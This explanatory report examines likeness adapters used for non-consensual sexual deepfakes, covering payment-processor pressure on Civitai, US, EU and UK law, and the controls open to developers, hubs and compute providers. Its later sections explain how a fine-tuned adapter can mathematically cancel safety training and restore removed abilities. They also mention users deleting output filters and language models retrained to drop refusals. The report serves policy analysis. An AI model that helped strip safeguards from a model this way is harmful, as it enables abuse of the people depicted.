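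Mastercard then said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that processors had cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7. Both statements can be true, since a processor may apply a network's rule more strictly than the network asked. But a developer whose game disappeared had nobody to appeal to, because the shop blamed the processor, the processor cited the network, and the network denied having made a decision.

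Similar restrictions have continued. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reports that in September 2026 pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service through which fans support artists, suspended works over "concerns raised by payment processors". Some of the posts were years old. The service at least named the cause openly, but artists couldn't have followed a standard that nobody applied when they posted their work.

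Losing both major card networks is much more serious for a site than losing an ordinary supplier, because those two networks handle most card payments outside China. Defenders may answer that a site can still publish whatever it likes without cards. Civitai has done so, but it had lost more than half of its buyers by September 2025. A small site with less than the "months of runway" Civitai said it had might have closed.

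The critics are right about the fetish bans and the lack of any appeal. Their argument is weaker against a narrow requirement that sites verify consent before offering a model of a real person. Mastercard's conditions for adult sites already come close to this, and a site can read them in advance, comply and keep its other content. To treat likeness models fairly, a payment company could extend those conditions to such models, publish the exact wording, give sites reasonable time to comply and hear appeals. The January ultimatum, at least as Civitai described it, met none of these standards.

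Payment companies would be better at enforcing a rule about likenesses than at writing one. They have no special knowledge of whether a satirist should be allowed to use a model of a president, and people who dislike their answer can't vote them out.

### Why Hugging Face feels less pressure

Payment companies have the most influence over sites that depend on many small purchases from the public, and these aren't always the sites with the weakest rules. Hugging Face takes cards, but it mainly sells subscriptions, storage and computing power to developers and companies. People can download adapters from it for free, and larger business customers can usually pay by invoice. A processor looking at its accounts would see a supplier of software tools that earns very little from anything sexual.

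A payment processor could still threaten to drop Hugging Face over the likeness models, as one did with Civitai over its mature content. It has less reason to do so, because the risk of a penalty is smaller and a large, respectable customer is worth more. Hugging Face would also lose less, because it could keep serving its largest customers without card payments, while Civitai's users needed cards to buy the currency the whole site ran on.

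Pressure from payment companies led a site that depended on consumer card payments to remove the models, but 404 Media found that users had moved copies to Hugging Face, which does not depend on those payments. Hugging Face's business customers, its owner Nvidia and governments are probably best placed to influence it.

Civitai has also been trying to reduce its dependence on payment companies. When it announced the separate safe-for-work site in October 2025, it described a longer-term plan for thousands of communities to run their own versions of Civitai, each with its own rules, so that no payment processor or government could shut them down. These communities could run on donations or cryptocurrency, or charge nothing, so a card company couldn't put pressure on one that allowed models of real people by withdrawing its service.

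## What the law requires of a site that hosts the model

Most laws against sexual deepfakes deal with pictures, or with services that make them. A likeness adapter is a file of numbers that produces nothing until someone loads it into a base model and enters a prompt. A host can therefore obey many of these laws and still offer the file. Its duties grow if it also runs the model for visitors or shows the pictures that come out. For a model of an adult who never agreed to it, the position is roughly this:

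| | Hosting the file | Running it for users | Showing a sexual picture made with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal duty to remove it, though a few state laws might apply | No federal ban, though more state laws might apply | Must remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request |
| European Union | Probably outside the AI Act's ban, but privacy law may require removal | Banned without reasonable safeguards | Must act once it knows the picture is illegal |
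| United Kingdom | Probably no offence if the model looks innocent, but privacy law may require removal | The user commits a crime by making the picture, and the host may have to reduce that risk | Must work to prevent such pictures and remove them quickly |

### The Take It Down Act

The main federal law in the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images and requires "covered platforms" to remove them on request. A covered platform is a site or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for what users post, "including messages, videos, images, games, and audio files". A site also counts if publishing or hosting non-consensual intimate images is a regular part of its business.

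Civitai almost certainly qualifies, because its users post pictures and comments. Hugging Face probably does too, because users upload nearly everything on the site. Models aren't on the list, but the word "including" suggests that the list only gives examples.

The removal duty, however, applies only to an "intimate visual depiction" on the platform. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, must send a signed request that includes identification of the image, information to help the site find it and a statement that she didn't consent. The site then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". A file hash is enough to identify those copies. A second picture from the same model isn't an identical copy, so she would need to find it and send another request.

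An adapter might itself count as an intimate visual depiction. The act takes this term from a 2022 law, which relies on the definition of "visual depiction" in the federal statute on child sexual abuse images. That definition includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and a lawyer could argue that an adapter's weights are such data.

The argument probably fails for an ordinary likeness model. The definition fits a file that encodes a particular picture, which software decodes. A portrait adapter does not encode a nude picture of its subject; the nudity in its output comes from the prompt, the base model or another adapter. The argument would be stronger for an adapter trained so heavily on a few explicit photographs that it reproduces one of them almost exactly.

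The criminal part of the act covers "digital forgery", meaning an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction", so a cartoon doesn't count. For a picture of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the defendant knowingly published it without consent, that the person pictured hadn't exposed what it shows in public or commercially, that it isn't a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the picture shows a minor.

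The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such a picture or threaten to, but not to make one. Someone who downloads an adapter and keeps the results private doesn't commit the crime, and neither does an uploader who shares the adapter with modest previews. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its briefing *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025), interprets the criminal part as aimed at users who post the images rather than at platforms. Ding and colleagues point out that victims therefore have to keep finding and reporting pictures while people use the tools to make new ones.

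The act didn't require Civitai to delete any likeness models, though 404 Media reported that Civitai cited the act when it banned them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The FTC (2026) began enforcement on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. Its first targets included 12 "nudify" websites, which it didn't name, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The FTC made no formal finding in its warning letter to them, but it mentioned penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If the agency counted each picture separately, a site that ignored valid requests to remove 100 pictures could owe up to $5.3 million. In September, the agency was still telling the public how to complain, in *How to report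 a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

The letters suggest that the FTC regards a site that generates pictures on demand as a covered platform, which would help the agency act against a hub that runs its own generator. But the FTC faulted the sites for lacking a removal process. The act gave it no power to order them to stop making fake nudes of people, even though they had hardly any other purpose. The act therefore poses little risk to a site that hosts portrait adapters.

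### Section 230 and the states

A US site sued for hosting a likeness model can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. The uploader made the model and the site stored it, so the site has a strong defence against most civil claims. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and a site loses it for material it helped create or develop.

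That last limit matters for on-site generation, where the host's own servers make the picture. The host can argue that one user supplied the adapter and another the prompt. But Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have both said it shouldn't protect what generative AI produces. A court could also have decided that Civitai's bounties went beyond storage, since the site ran a paid system for ordering models, though its users chose whom to request.

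Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, which is important because the states have gone further than Congress. Ding and colleagues report that nearly all of them have some law on AI-generated intimate images, with inconsistent definitions of who counts as a creator. Three come closest to the distributor of a model:

- **Tennessee.** The ELVIS Act of 2024 lets people sue anyone who makes available an algorithm, software or other tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice, if the distributor knows that the person hasn't authorised it.
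- **Arkansas.** Under HB1529, enacted in 2025, the attorney general can sue a "provider or developer" of prompt-based image technology that someone used to make an unlawful deepfake, if it lacked reasonable safeguards.
- **Minnesota.** HF 1606 bans technology that generates a realistic "intimate part" not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the lawsuit over it.

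Tennessee's law fits likeness models almost perfectly, because their whole purpose is to reproduce one particular person. It doesn't require any sexual use, so modest previews are no defence. Its main supporters were musicians worried about cloned voices, which probably explains why it covers tools so directly. It is uncertain whether the law applies to a host, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property includes state rights over a person's likeness. The Third Circuit has held that it does, while the Ninth Circuit has limited the exception to federal rights.

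Arkansas' law is a better fit for a hub that runs models than for one that only stores them. A portrait adapter has no prompt filter, and its uploader can't add one that would still work after the file is downloaded. A strict reading of "reasonable safeguards" would therefore make publishing such files very risky. A host could argue that it is neither the provider nor the developer of someone else's adapter.

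Minnesota's ban seems written for software that edits a photograph to make the person in it appear nude. Users of a likeness model often start from a prompt, so it is unclear what would count as the "original image." On July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it. A federal judge twice refused, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the law passed. An appeals court temporarily blocked the law on October 2, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). None of these orders settled whether a state may ban the tool itself rather than the images it produces.

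The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, is similar to Tennessee's law. The version senators reintroduced in April 2025 would give people a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It would make people liable for distributing a product or service "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people. It would also count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, which would remove the host's main defence. In 2026, Ding and colleagues still found no federal protection against the making of intimate deepfakes, so Congress had evidently not passed the bill by then.

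Officials can sometimes use older laws. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under California's law against unfair business practices. The sites had together received more than 200 million visits, and Ding and colleagues report that ten have since shut down. But those sites advertised undressing as their service, and it is much harder to bring such a case over a file labelled a portrait adapter.

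### The European ban on nudification systems

The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 to ban systems that make non-consensual intimate material. The ban took effect on December 2, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It forbids releasing or using an AI system that makes or alters realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. For the provider, meaning roughly the developer who releases the system, the ban applies in either of two situations:

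- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training or features make it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent it and correct misuse.

An organisation that merely uses a system breaks the ban only if it uses it for the purpose of making such material.

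The ban is hard to apply to an adapter because it covers "systems", which the AI Act distinguishes from models. The act's original recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, describe a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter is less than a whole model. The ban's term for releasing a system is "placing on the market", which the act defines as making it available for the first time. A site that passes on someone else's product would more naturally count as a distributor, and the ban doesn't list distribution. A host that only stores adapters therefore has two good arguments that it isn't violating the ban.

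A hub that runs the same adapter is in a much weaker legal position. Its generator has an interface and is plainly a system. Users can load a likeness adapter with a click, which is hardly a significant technical modification, and sexual pictures of real people are clearly foreseeable after what happened on Civitai's generator in 2023. The operator therefore needs safeguards that work. The person who built a Hugging Face Space would presumably be its provider, but Hugging Face's role is less clear.

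*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the possible safeguards lawmakers had in mind, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and accepting reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Civitai's old list of blocked celebrity names would almost certainly fail that test, but OctoML's crude filter on all nudity might pass.

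Under the recitals, the distributor of a system whose declared purpose is making intimate pictures of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent. This is close to a consent rule, but it applies only to openly sexual systems. The ban also excludes cartoonish pictures and partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems. The recitals soften this slightly. What a provider must do after someone defeats its safeguards depends on how it released the system, so a developer presumably won't have to recall downloaded copies if it has no way to do so.

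The act mostly doesn't cover people who make pictures at home, because it exempts individuals from a user's obligations when their activity is "purely personal" and non-professional. The ban will therefore mainly affect businesses, although Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as targeting both companies and users who create non-consensual intimate content. Individuals are instead subject to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes, but leaves each country to decide whether creating them privately is a crime.

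Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two. A small hub with €10 million in turnover could be fined at most €700,000. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

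### Notices and personal data

Before the ban, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, thought existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already partly addressed sexual deepfakes, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. The Digital Services Act may be more useful than the ban when a site hosts a file of model weights.

The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as any "information" that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. An adapter is clearly information. Every hosting service, however small, must let people report illegal content electronically, decide on the reports in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and tell the person who made the report what it decided. A host isn't liable for what users store unless it knows that something is illegal and fails to act quickly. A precise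 report can give it that knowledge, but only if a careful host could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users upload.

It is unclear which law a likeness model breaks, but the best candidate is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion concluding that an AI model designed to provide information about the people in its training data inherently contains personal data. One of its examples was a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model fine-tuned on photographs to imitate a face.

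On this view, anyone who publishes a likeness model is processing the subject's personal data and needs a lawful basis for it. The subject can object and ask for erasure without showing that anyone made a sexual picture. The GDPR also requires countries to protect journalism and artistic expression, which gives a satirist a defence that a stranger who publishes a model of a private woman would struggle to use. The Board's opinion doesn't bind courts, though, and a host might reasonably say that a report can't settle the question because it requires legal examination.

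The EU's Court of Justice increased hosts' legal exposure in December 2025 with its ruling in *Russmedia*. Someone had posted an advertisement on an online marketplace that used a woman's photographs and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace was responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in the advertisement. The marketplace should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. It couldn't use the immunity of hosts to avoid these duties. A court could easily extend that reasoning to an adapter published under a woman's name with the tag "porn". Extending it to an adapter with modest previews would be harder, because such an adapter reveals nothing so obviously sensitive.

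### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to "user-to-user services", which White & Case's *UK Online Safety Act* describes as services where people can share content that others may encounter. These services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove any they find. The act's definition of content includes "data of any description", so it covers model weights as well as images. But content is illegal only if possessing, publishing or otherwise dealing with it amounts to an offence the act covers, and most of the relevant offences concern images.

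In England and Wales, it has been a crime since January 2024 to share an intimate image, real or fake, that appears to show someone who didn't consent. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to. Unlike the US federal law, this covers images that are never shared. Someone who uploads a portrait adapter doesn't create an intimate image by doing so, but he might still fall under the general law on encouraging or assisting crime if prosecutors could prove he believed others would use the file to create such images.

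In January 2026, after people had used Grok to digitally undress thousands of women, ministers said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images. The word "designed" would cover nudify apps and openly pornographic likeness models, but probably not an adapter whose page mentions only portraits. The bill's offence on tools for generating child sexual abuse images is broader. It covers anything made or adapted for that purpose, including information in electronic form, a description that plainly fits model weights.

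A site that lets users share the images they generate there is a user-to-user service and has to manage the risk of illegal images. On-site generation may fall outside those duties if only the person who typed the prompt can see the result, though UK rules on pornography can still require age checks.

Civitai blocked visitors from the UK rather than comply with the act. The block began at 11:59 p.m. UTC on July 24, 2025, the day before the act's codes on protecting children came into force. In its notice, which a user copied into the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, Civitai blamed "biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments, and personal liability for staff". It somewhat overstated the first item, since the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, also accepts other ways of checking age, such as credit card checks.

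Civitai doesn't seem to have withdrawn from the UK because of likeness models. It had banned them two months earlier, and the notice was about the cost of running any site that hosts user content. The withdrawal is decent evidence that general safety rules can drive a medium-sized model-sharing site out of a country, but it doesn't show that UK law required anything about likeness models.

Blocking UK visitors makes it harder for people in Britain to download models, but it also makes it harder for a British woman to check whether the site has a model of her, which people elsewhere could still use. Ofcom (2025) said in an update on its investigations that sites which had restricted UK access would stay on its watchlist. Ofcom had also fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to engage with it. A fine that small is unlikely to worry the owners of a foreign site with no staff or assets in the UK.

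### One report in three jurisdictions

Suppose a woman with a small online following finds an adapter of herself on a hub. The previews show her in a winter coat, and the description mentions only portraits. She has heard that people are making nude pictures with it, but has none to show. She asks the hub to remove the adapter.

If a woman in the United States reports a model made to reproduce her but can't point to an intimate picture on the site, the 48-hour removal deadline doesn't apply. The hub can remove the file under its own rules or leave it up. In Tennessee, she has a promising claim against the uploader if she can identify them. Her report would help show that the hub now knows she never agreed, but Section 230 may still protect the hub. If the uploader included her selfies in a training set on the same page, a copyright complaint might work faster than any deepfake law.

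In the EU, the hub must consider her report and answer it. She would do best to base the report on the GDPR and say that the file was trained on photographs of her without permission, instead of arguing about nudity the page doesn't show. If the hub refuses, she can complain to a national privacy regulator. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Hugging Face has an office in Paris. Her case is good but largely untested.

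In the UK, she can make a similar request because the country kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Online Safety Act also lets her complain, but the hub could fairly conclude that a modest adapter isn't illegal content.

If the hub also offers the adapter on its own generator, the woman it depicts no longer has to show in the EU that the file is unlawful. She only has to show that the system can readily produce nude pictures of her and lacks adequate safeguards. The hub could satisfy the AI Act by disabling the adapter on its generator and leaving the download available, but it could then no longer supervise how the adapter is used.

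If someone posts a nude picture to the adapter's page, all three jurisdictions give the woman it depicts a strong claim to have it removed, but none automatically requires the site to remove the model that made the picture.

### Makers and users, or hosts

Some critics think lawmakers should concentrate on the people who make and spread the images, since the uploader chose whose face to copy and the user chose to undress her. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". The incentives support at least part of that complaint, because a platform that wrongly keeps a picture risks $53,088, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims over the removal. Ding and colleagues note that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' campaign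 group, has also criticised the act as vague and overbroad, with too few safeguards against misuse.

In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) raises a related objection to bans on tools. He thinks people should shun nudify apps and their users, but considers Minnesota's ban "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. The EU's ban is narrower in that it allows intimate pictures of people who have explicitly agreed.

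Companies have an interest in this argument too. *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026) describes how xAI sued a user over child sexual abuse images while facing lawsuits over the same problem. The user may well deserve to be sued, but xAI built and promoted the generator, so it can't plausibly be a bystander.

A host of adapters is closer to being one, so the objection deserves more weight there. But relying on makers and users alone is impractical because most are anonymous, many live abroad, and a person who generates pictures at home leaves nothing for the victim or the police to find. The UK's offence of creating an image is right in principle, but it will mostly catch people whose devices the police search for some other reason. The host is easy to find and can stop further downloads from its site in a minute.

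A law could hold a host responsible without punishing it for every upload, by requiring it to act only after the person depicted, or her representative, has proved her identity and reported a model made to reproduce her. A general repository wouldn't have to scan millions of files, and the uploader could appeal if the model was satire or she had agreed to it. False reports would be less of a problem than with pictures, because a reviewer can compare a face with a model's output more easily than judge whether a stranger consented to a photograph. Tennessee's definition of the tool and the EU's procedure for reports would supply most of the wording.

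## What the case shows about controlling modified models

A sexual picture made with a likeness model depends on several parties. A developer released the base model, somebody wrote the training software, and a hub stored the adapter. A company may have rented out the graphics card, and a user typed the prompt. The same parties are involved whenever people modify a model whose weights are public, so likeness models give some idea of what each can control.

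| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it can't recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Its training data and its own tests | The release, and some abilities of the unmodified model | Downloaded weights |
| Maker of training tools | Photographs and captions, if the tool runs online | Training on its own service | Copies of the software, and finished adapters |
| Hub | The file, its page, the uploader and the number of downloads | Publication, search and on-site generation | Downloaded adapters |
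| Computing company | The customer, and also the prompts and pictures if it runs the model itself | Use of its own machines | Pictures already made |
| End user | Everything | The abusive picture | Pictures already shared |

### What a developer can build in

A developer's choice of what a model learns can matter a great deal if nobody changes the model afterwards. Ding and colleagues write that DeepNude, the 2019 undressing program, couldn't produce pictures of men because its training data contained only images of women.

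Users can fine-tune an open model to restore abilities its developer tried to remove. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data stops a model from generating them. They used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for abuse material. If the filter missed even a small percentage of the pictures of children, users needed only a few more attempts to generate the stand-in than with an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on pictures of children further reduced the number of extra attempts, and could restore the model's ability to generate such pictures even after perfect filtering. The researchers concluded that current filters give open-weight models no protection and make them worse at generating harmless pictures related to children.

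Filtering training data is probably even less useful against likeness models, because these adapters are made to add a face that the base model can't draw well. The technique would still work if a developer deleted every actress from the data. Removing nudity is more of an obstacle, but users also share adapters that add it back. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters that Wagner and Cetinic found on Civitai was for producing nude bodies with Stability AI's SDXL model, and it had 363,060 downloads.

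Wagner and Cetinic also tested how much users' versions differed from the developer's. They prompted the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai with "woman" and "man", using the same settings and random starting point. The women in the images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on which most of the ten were based, showed the same bias less strongly. One picture per prompt is very little data, but the result suggests that improving a base model may do little for people who use modified versions of it.

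Developers can also train a finished model to avoid certain pictures. The arithmetic of adapters helps explain why this is fragile. Suppose the safety training adds a correction S to a layer, so that the released weights are W + S. A user's adapter then changes them to

W + S + BA

If S has rank r or less, B and A can be chosen so that BA equals −S, which restores W exactly. The user doesn't need to know S, because training on the unwanted kind of picture moves the weights in roughly the right direction. Real safety training may make a more complicated change, but the user only has to recover one ability.

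Some researchers are trying to make such limits harder to undo. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, by the political scientist Robert Gorwa and the legal scholar Michael Veale, notes that these methods need a clear list of harms when the model is trained. That may be possible for nudity, but it is much harder for likenesses, because a model learns a woman's face from 20 photographs in much the same way as it learns what somebody's dog looks like. A developer that blocked models from learning faces would probably also block much of what hobbyists want from an open model.

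*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) is more hopeful about what developers can do. It found that a small number of open-weight models had become the main tools for making photorealistic intimate videos without consent, as had happened earlier with still images. If so, decisions by a few companies could affect most of the later abuse. The paper accepts that no defence is perfect but argues that careful data selection and newer safeguards can make abuse substantially harder. This is compatible with the results of Cretu and colleagues if "harder" means that users must first find or train an adapter. Little published research measures how much that extra step reduces abuse.

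### Stability AI's licence reaches Civitai

A developer can also attach conditions to a model and rely on others to follow them. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective July 31, 2025, prohibits using the company's technology to make sexually explicit content, whether or not the person depicted agreed, and to impersonate others without consent or a legal right. It also covers people who run the weights on their own computers. Apart from reporting child abuse material to the authorities, the only consequence it mentions is losing access to the company's products and services, which hardly matters to someone who has already downloaded the model.

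Civitai acted before the deadline. In Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), dated July 29, the company announced these changes:

- It would remove the affected models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, from its image generator.
- It would take down pictures rated R or higher that users had made with those models or their derivatives. There were fewer than 6,000, and uploaders had seven days to save them.
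- It would remove 563 adapters and other derivatives from the generator, but continue to offer them for download.
- Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SDXL's derivatives would remain available for explicit pictures.

The licence affected Civitai quickly, but the effect was small. Wagner and Cetinic had counted 40.6 million images and 231,252 models on the site in January. Compared with those totals, Civitai removed less than 0.015% of the images and restricted 563 models, or about 0.24%. The company said people had made very limited use of those models.

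The popular older models were probably exempt because they came out under earlier licences. A developer can write stricter terms for its next model but may have no right to change the terms of one people already have. Stability AI's policy also doesn't apply to Flux, which comes from another company and accounted for about 69% of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues.

Civitai's response also shows how a hub can comply with a licence while doing little to limit private use. It enforced the new terms on its generator and public pages, where it could see what people made. People could still download one of the 563 derivatives to make explicit pictures privately. Allowing those downloads didn't necessarily break the policy, since the same files can make innocent pictures. The episode can't show how a licence would affect likeness models, because Civitai had banned those two months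 earlier.

### Why licences are difficult to enforce

Civitai had a business to protect and probably wanted access to Stability AI's future models. An anonymous user has much less to lose. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a law article, found that model creators had suspended some accounts, but that none had tried to enforce their terms of use by seeking damages or a court order.

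The article suggests they may have had good reason. Copyright law largely doesn't protect model weights or their outputs, so it is unclear whether the developer owns anything to license. A developer could instead sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law may override the claim.

A developer also has to find out about the breach. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) argues that tools for tracking compliance are lacking, even though licences restricting harmful uses have become more common and some official bodies encourage them. For example, PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models with a licence that rules out "unethical usage". When someone runs an image model at home, the developer doesn't see the prompts or pictures that could reveal a breach of the licence.

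Hugging Face has promoted a family of these licences called OpenRAIL. Gorwa and Veale cite figures showing that the share of the site's model pages with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. One version ends the user's permission if they make "undeclared" realistic pictures of people. That condition could help against deception, but someone who labels a sexual picture as fake has arguably declared it. In *Position*, a paper on how AI researchers approach deepfakes, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) point out that forums for sexual deepfakes routinely label them. Viewers then know that the picture isn't real, but the woman in it still hasn't consented to it.

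If the developer doesn't enforce the licence, the hub must decide whether to. Gorwa and Veale describe licences used this way as "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation". Staff have to interpret words such as "realistic" in many different licences, some of which have odd terms. The licence that Hugging Face cited when it removed the Xi Jinping voice models, for example, prohibited all religious and political activities. Gorwa and Veale recommend that hubs enforce licences only from an approved list whose terms they could apply in practice.

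Wagner and Cetinic also cite a critique by Cui and Araujo (2024), *Rethinking Use-Restricted Open-Source Licenses for Regulating Abuse of Generative Models*, on the shortcomings of this approach. The Stability AI case supports a limited defence of licences, which can give a cooperative hub clear instructions but are a poor way to control people who have already chosen to break a rule.

### Training tools and published methods

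Makers of training tools are well placed to catch a likeness model before it is trained. A tool that runs online receives the photographs and captions, so its operator could check for 20 pictures of the same face and ask for proof of consent. The operator could also refuse plainly abusive captions. Wagner and Cetinic found the word "rape" in the captions of 2.1% of the popular Civitai models whose captions they could read.

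Many people train adapters with open-source programs on their own computers. The maker of such a program could add a check but wouldn't see the results, and a user could remove the check or keep an older version. Wagner and Cetinic favour improving these tools anyway. Better default captioning programs might reduce the number of models that are sexual by accident, since most hobbyists probably use whatever their software suggests. But they would make little difference to someone who wants to reproduce a particular woman's face.

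Qiwei and colleagues would intervene earlier, when researchers publish new methods. They propose giving only approved users access to the best techniques for copying a person from a few photographs. They cite an analysis that found that MrDeepFakes linked to deepfake tools whose code pages cited 43 academic papers. This proposal comes too late for LoRA, which has been public since 2021 and has many ordinary uses. It could still slow the spread of better methods, including those that work from a single photograph.

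The researchers also examined 39 highly cited papers on defences against deepfakes. Thirty-four didn't mention sexual images made without consent, five mentioned them in passing, and none designed a defence for them. This partly reflects how the researchers searched, since they required words such as "detection" or "watermark" and would have missed many papers on other defences. It is still fair evidence that research on detecting deepfakes has concentrated on deceived viewers and paid little attention to the people depicted.

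The person depicted can also try to make her photographs harder to learn from. Several programs alter a picture in ways that people can hardly see but that disrupt training. Wagner and Cetinic describe a constant arms race in which newer models overcome these protections. Qiwei and colleagues agree that the protections are brittle, but think they may deter teenagers and former partners who don't know how to remove them. An actress can't protect the thousands of photographs of her that are already online, and training an adapter takes only 20 photographs.

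### What a hub can judge

Gorwa and Veale call model-sharing hubs a possible "regulatory access point", meaning a place where regulators can affect many users by regulating one company. The company running a hub knows who uploaded a likeness model and how the model's page presents it, and can end public access to the model with one decision. Neither the base-model developer nor the computing company usually has all of this information.

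Three ways of judging a model can be compared with standards of legal responsibility. Judging its intended use is like asking about a person's intent. Acting on known misuse is like holding someone responsible for what they know. Judging what a model could do is closest to strict liability, under which someone can be responsible without intent or knowledge. Intended use is the easiest test to apply to a likeness model. A base model could also produce sexual pictures of many people, but a hub that removed every model with that ability would have few image models left.

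Hubs often make a questionable model harder to use instead of removing it. They can turn off the feature that runs it in the browser, require an account, or ask users to accept conditions and leave contact details. Gorwa and Veale warn that the last of these may be "friction theatre", since hubs don't verify the contact details. Hugging Face's staff couldn't find a licence or access system that would ensure people used GPT-4chan, the model trained on extremist posts, only for research.

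Staff also need enough expertise to judge the models that outsiders report. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" listing what a report should include. For a likeness model, the pack could need only the page address, proof of identity and about ten photographs, which is enough for a test such as PAIA. They also suggest relying more on outside experts, because a small hub can't examine every model for every possible harm.

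If the main hubs become strict, some users will look for a more lenient host. By late 2023, somebody had already launched a peer-to-peer hub designed to prevent moderation. Users' computers pass files to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. But such a service has to attract uploaders and help other users find their work, so it isn't an immediate replacement for a popular site.

### Computing companies and users

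A company that runs image models for its customers can check prompts and pictures, as OctoML did for Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic describe another provider, Haidra, which blocks abusive pictures on a decentralised network of computers. Haidra uses the same kind of tagging program that hobbyists use to write training captions. The program's large sexual vocabulary can make a new adapter more sexual, but it also helps the program recognise pictures to block.

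A company that only rents out a machine typically knows who paid and how long the machine ran. To learn more, it would have to inspect customers' files, which most customers would have good reason to oppose. People can also make likeness models without renting a machine, because one home graphics card is enough.

Companies that rent out computing power may have more control over changes to larger models. Hu and colleagues needed 350 gigabytes of memory to train an adapter for GPT-3, about as much as 15 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Newer methods need less memory, and many useful language models are much smaller than GPT-3, but someone modifying one of the largest models is still more likely to need rented machines than someone making a likeness model.

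The end user knows what a picture is for, but can also turn off the safeguards. Filters on prompts and pictures are usually separate from the model's weights, so someone running the model at home can delete them. Qiwei and colleagues therefore object that most safety techniques for image models assume a cooperative operator. Criminal law applies whatever software the user runs, but the police have to discover the picture before they can enforce it.

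### Another kind of harmful fine-tune

Language models that users have retrained to drop their safeguards raise a similar problem. They answer requests that the original developer taught the model to refuse, and people share them on Hugging Face. They have some of the features that made likeness models easier to control:

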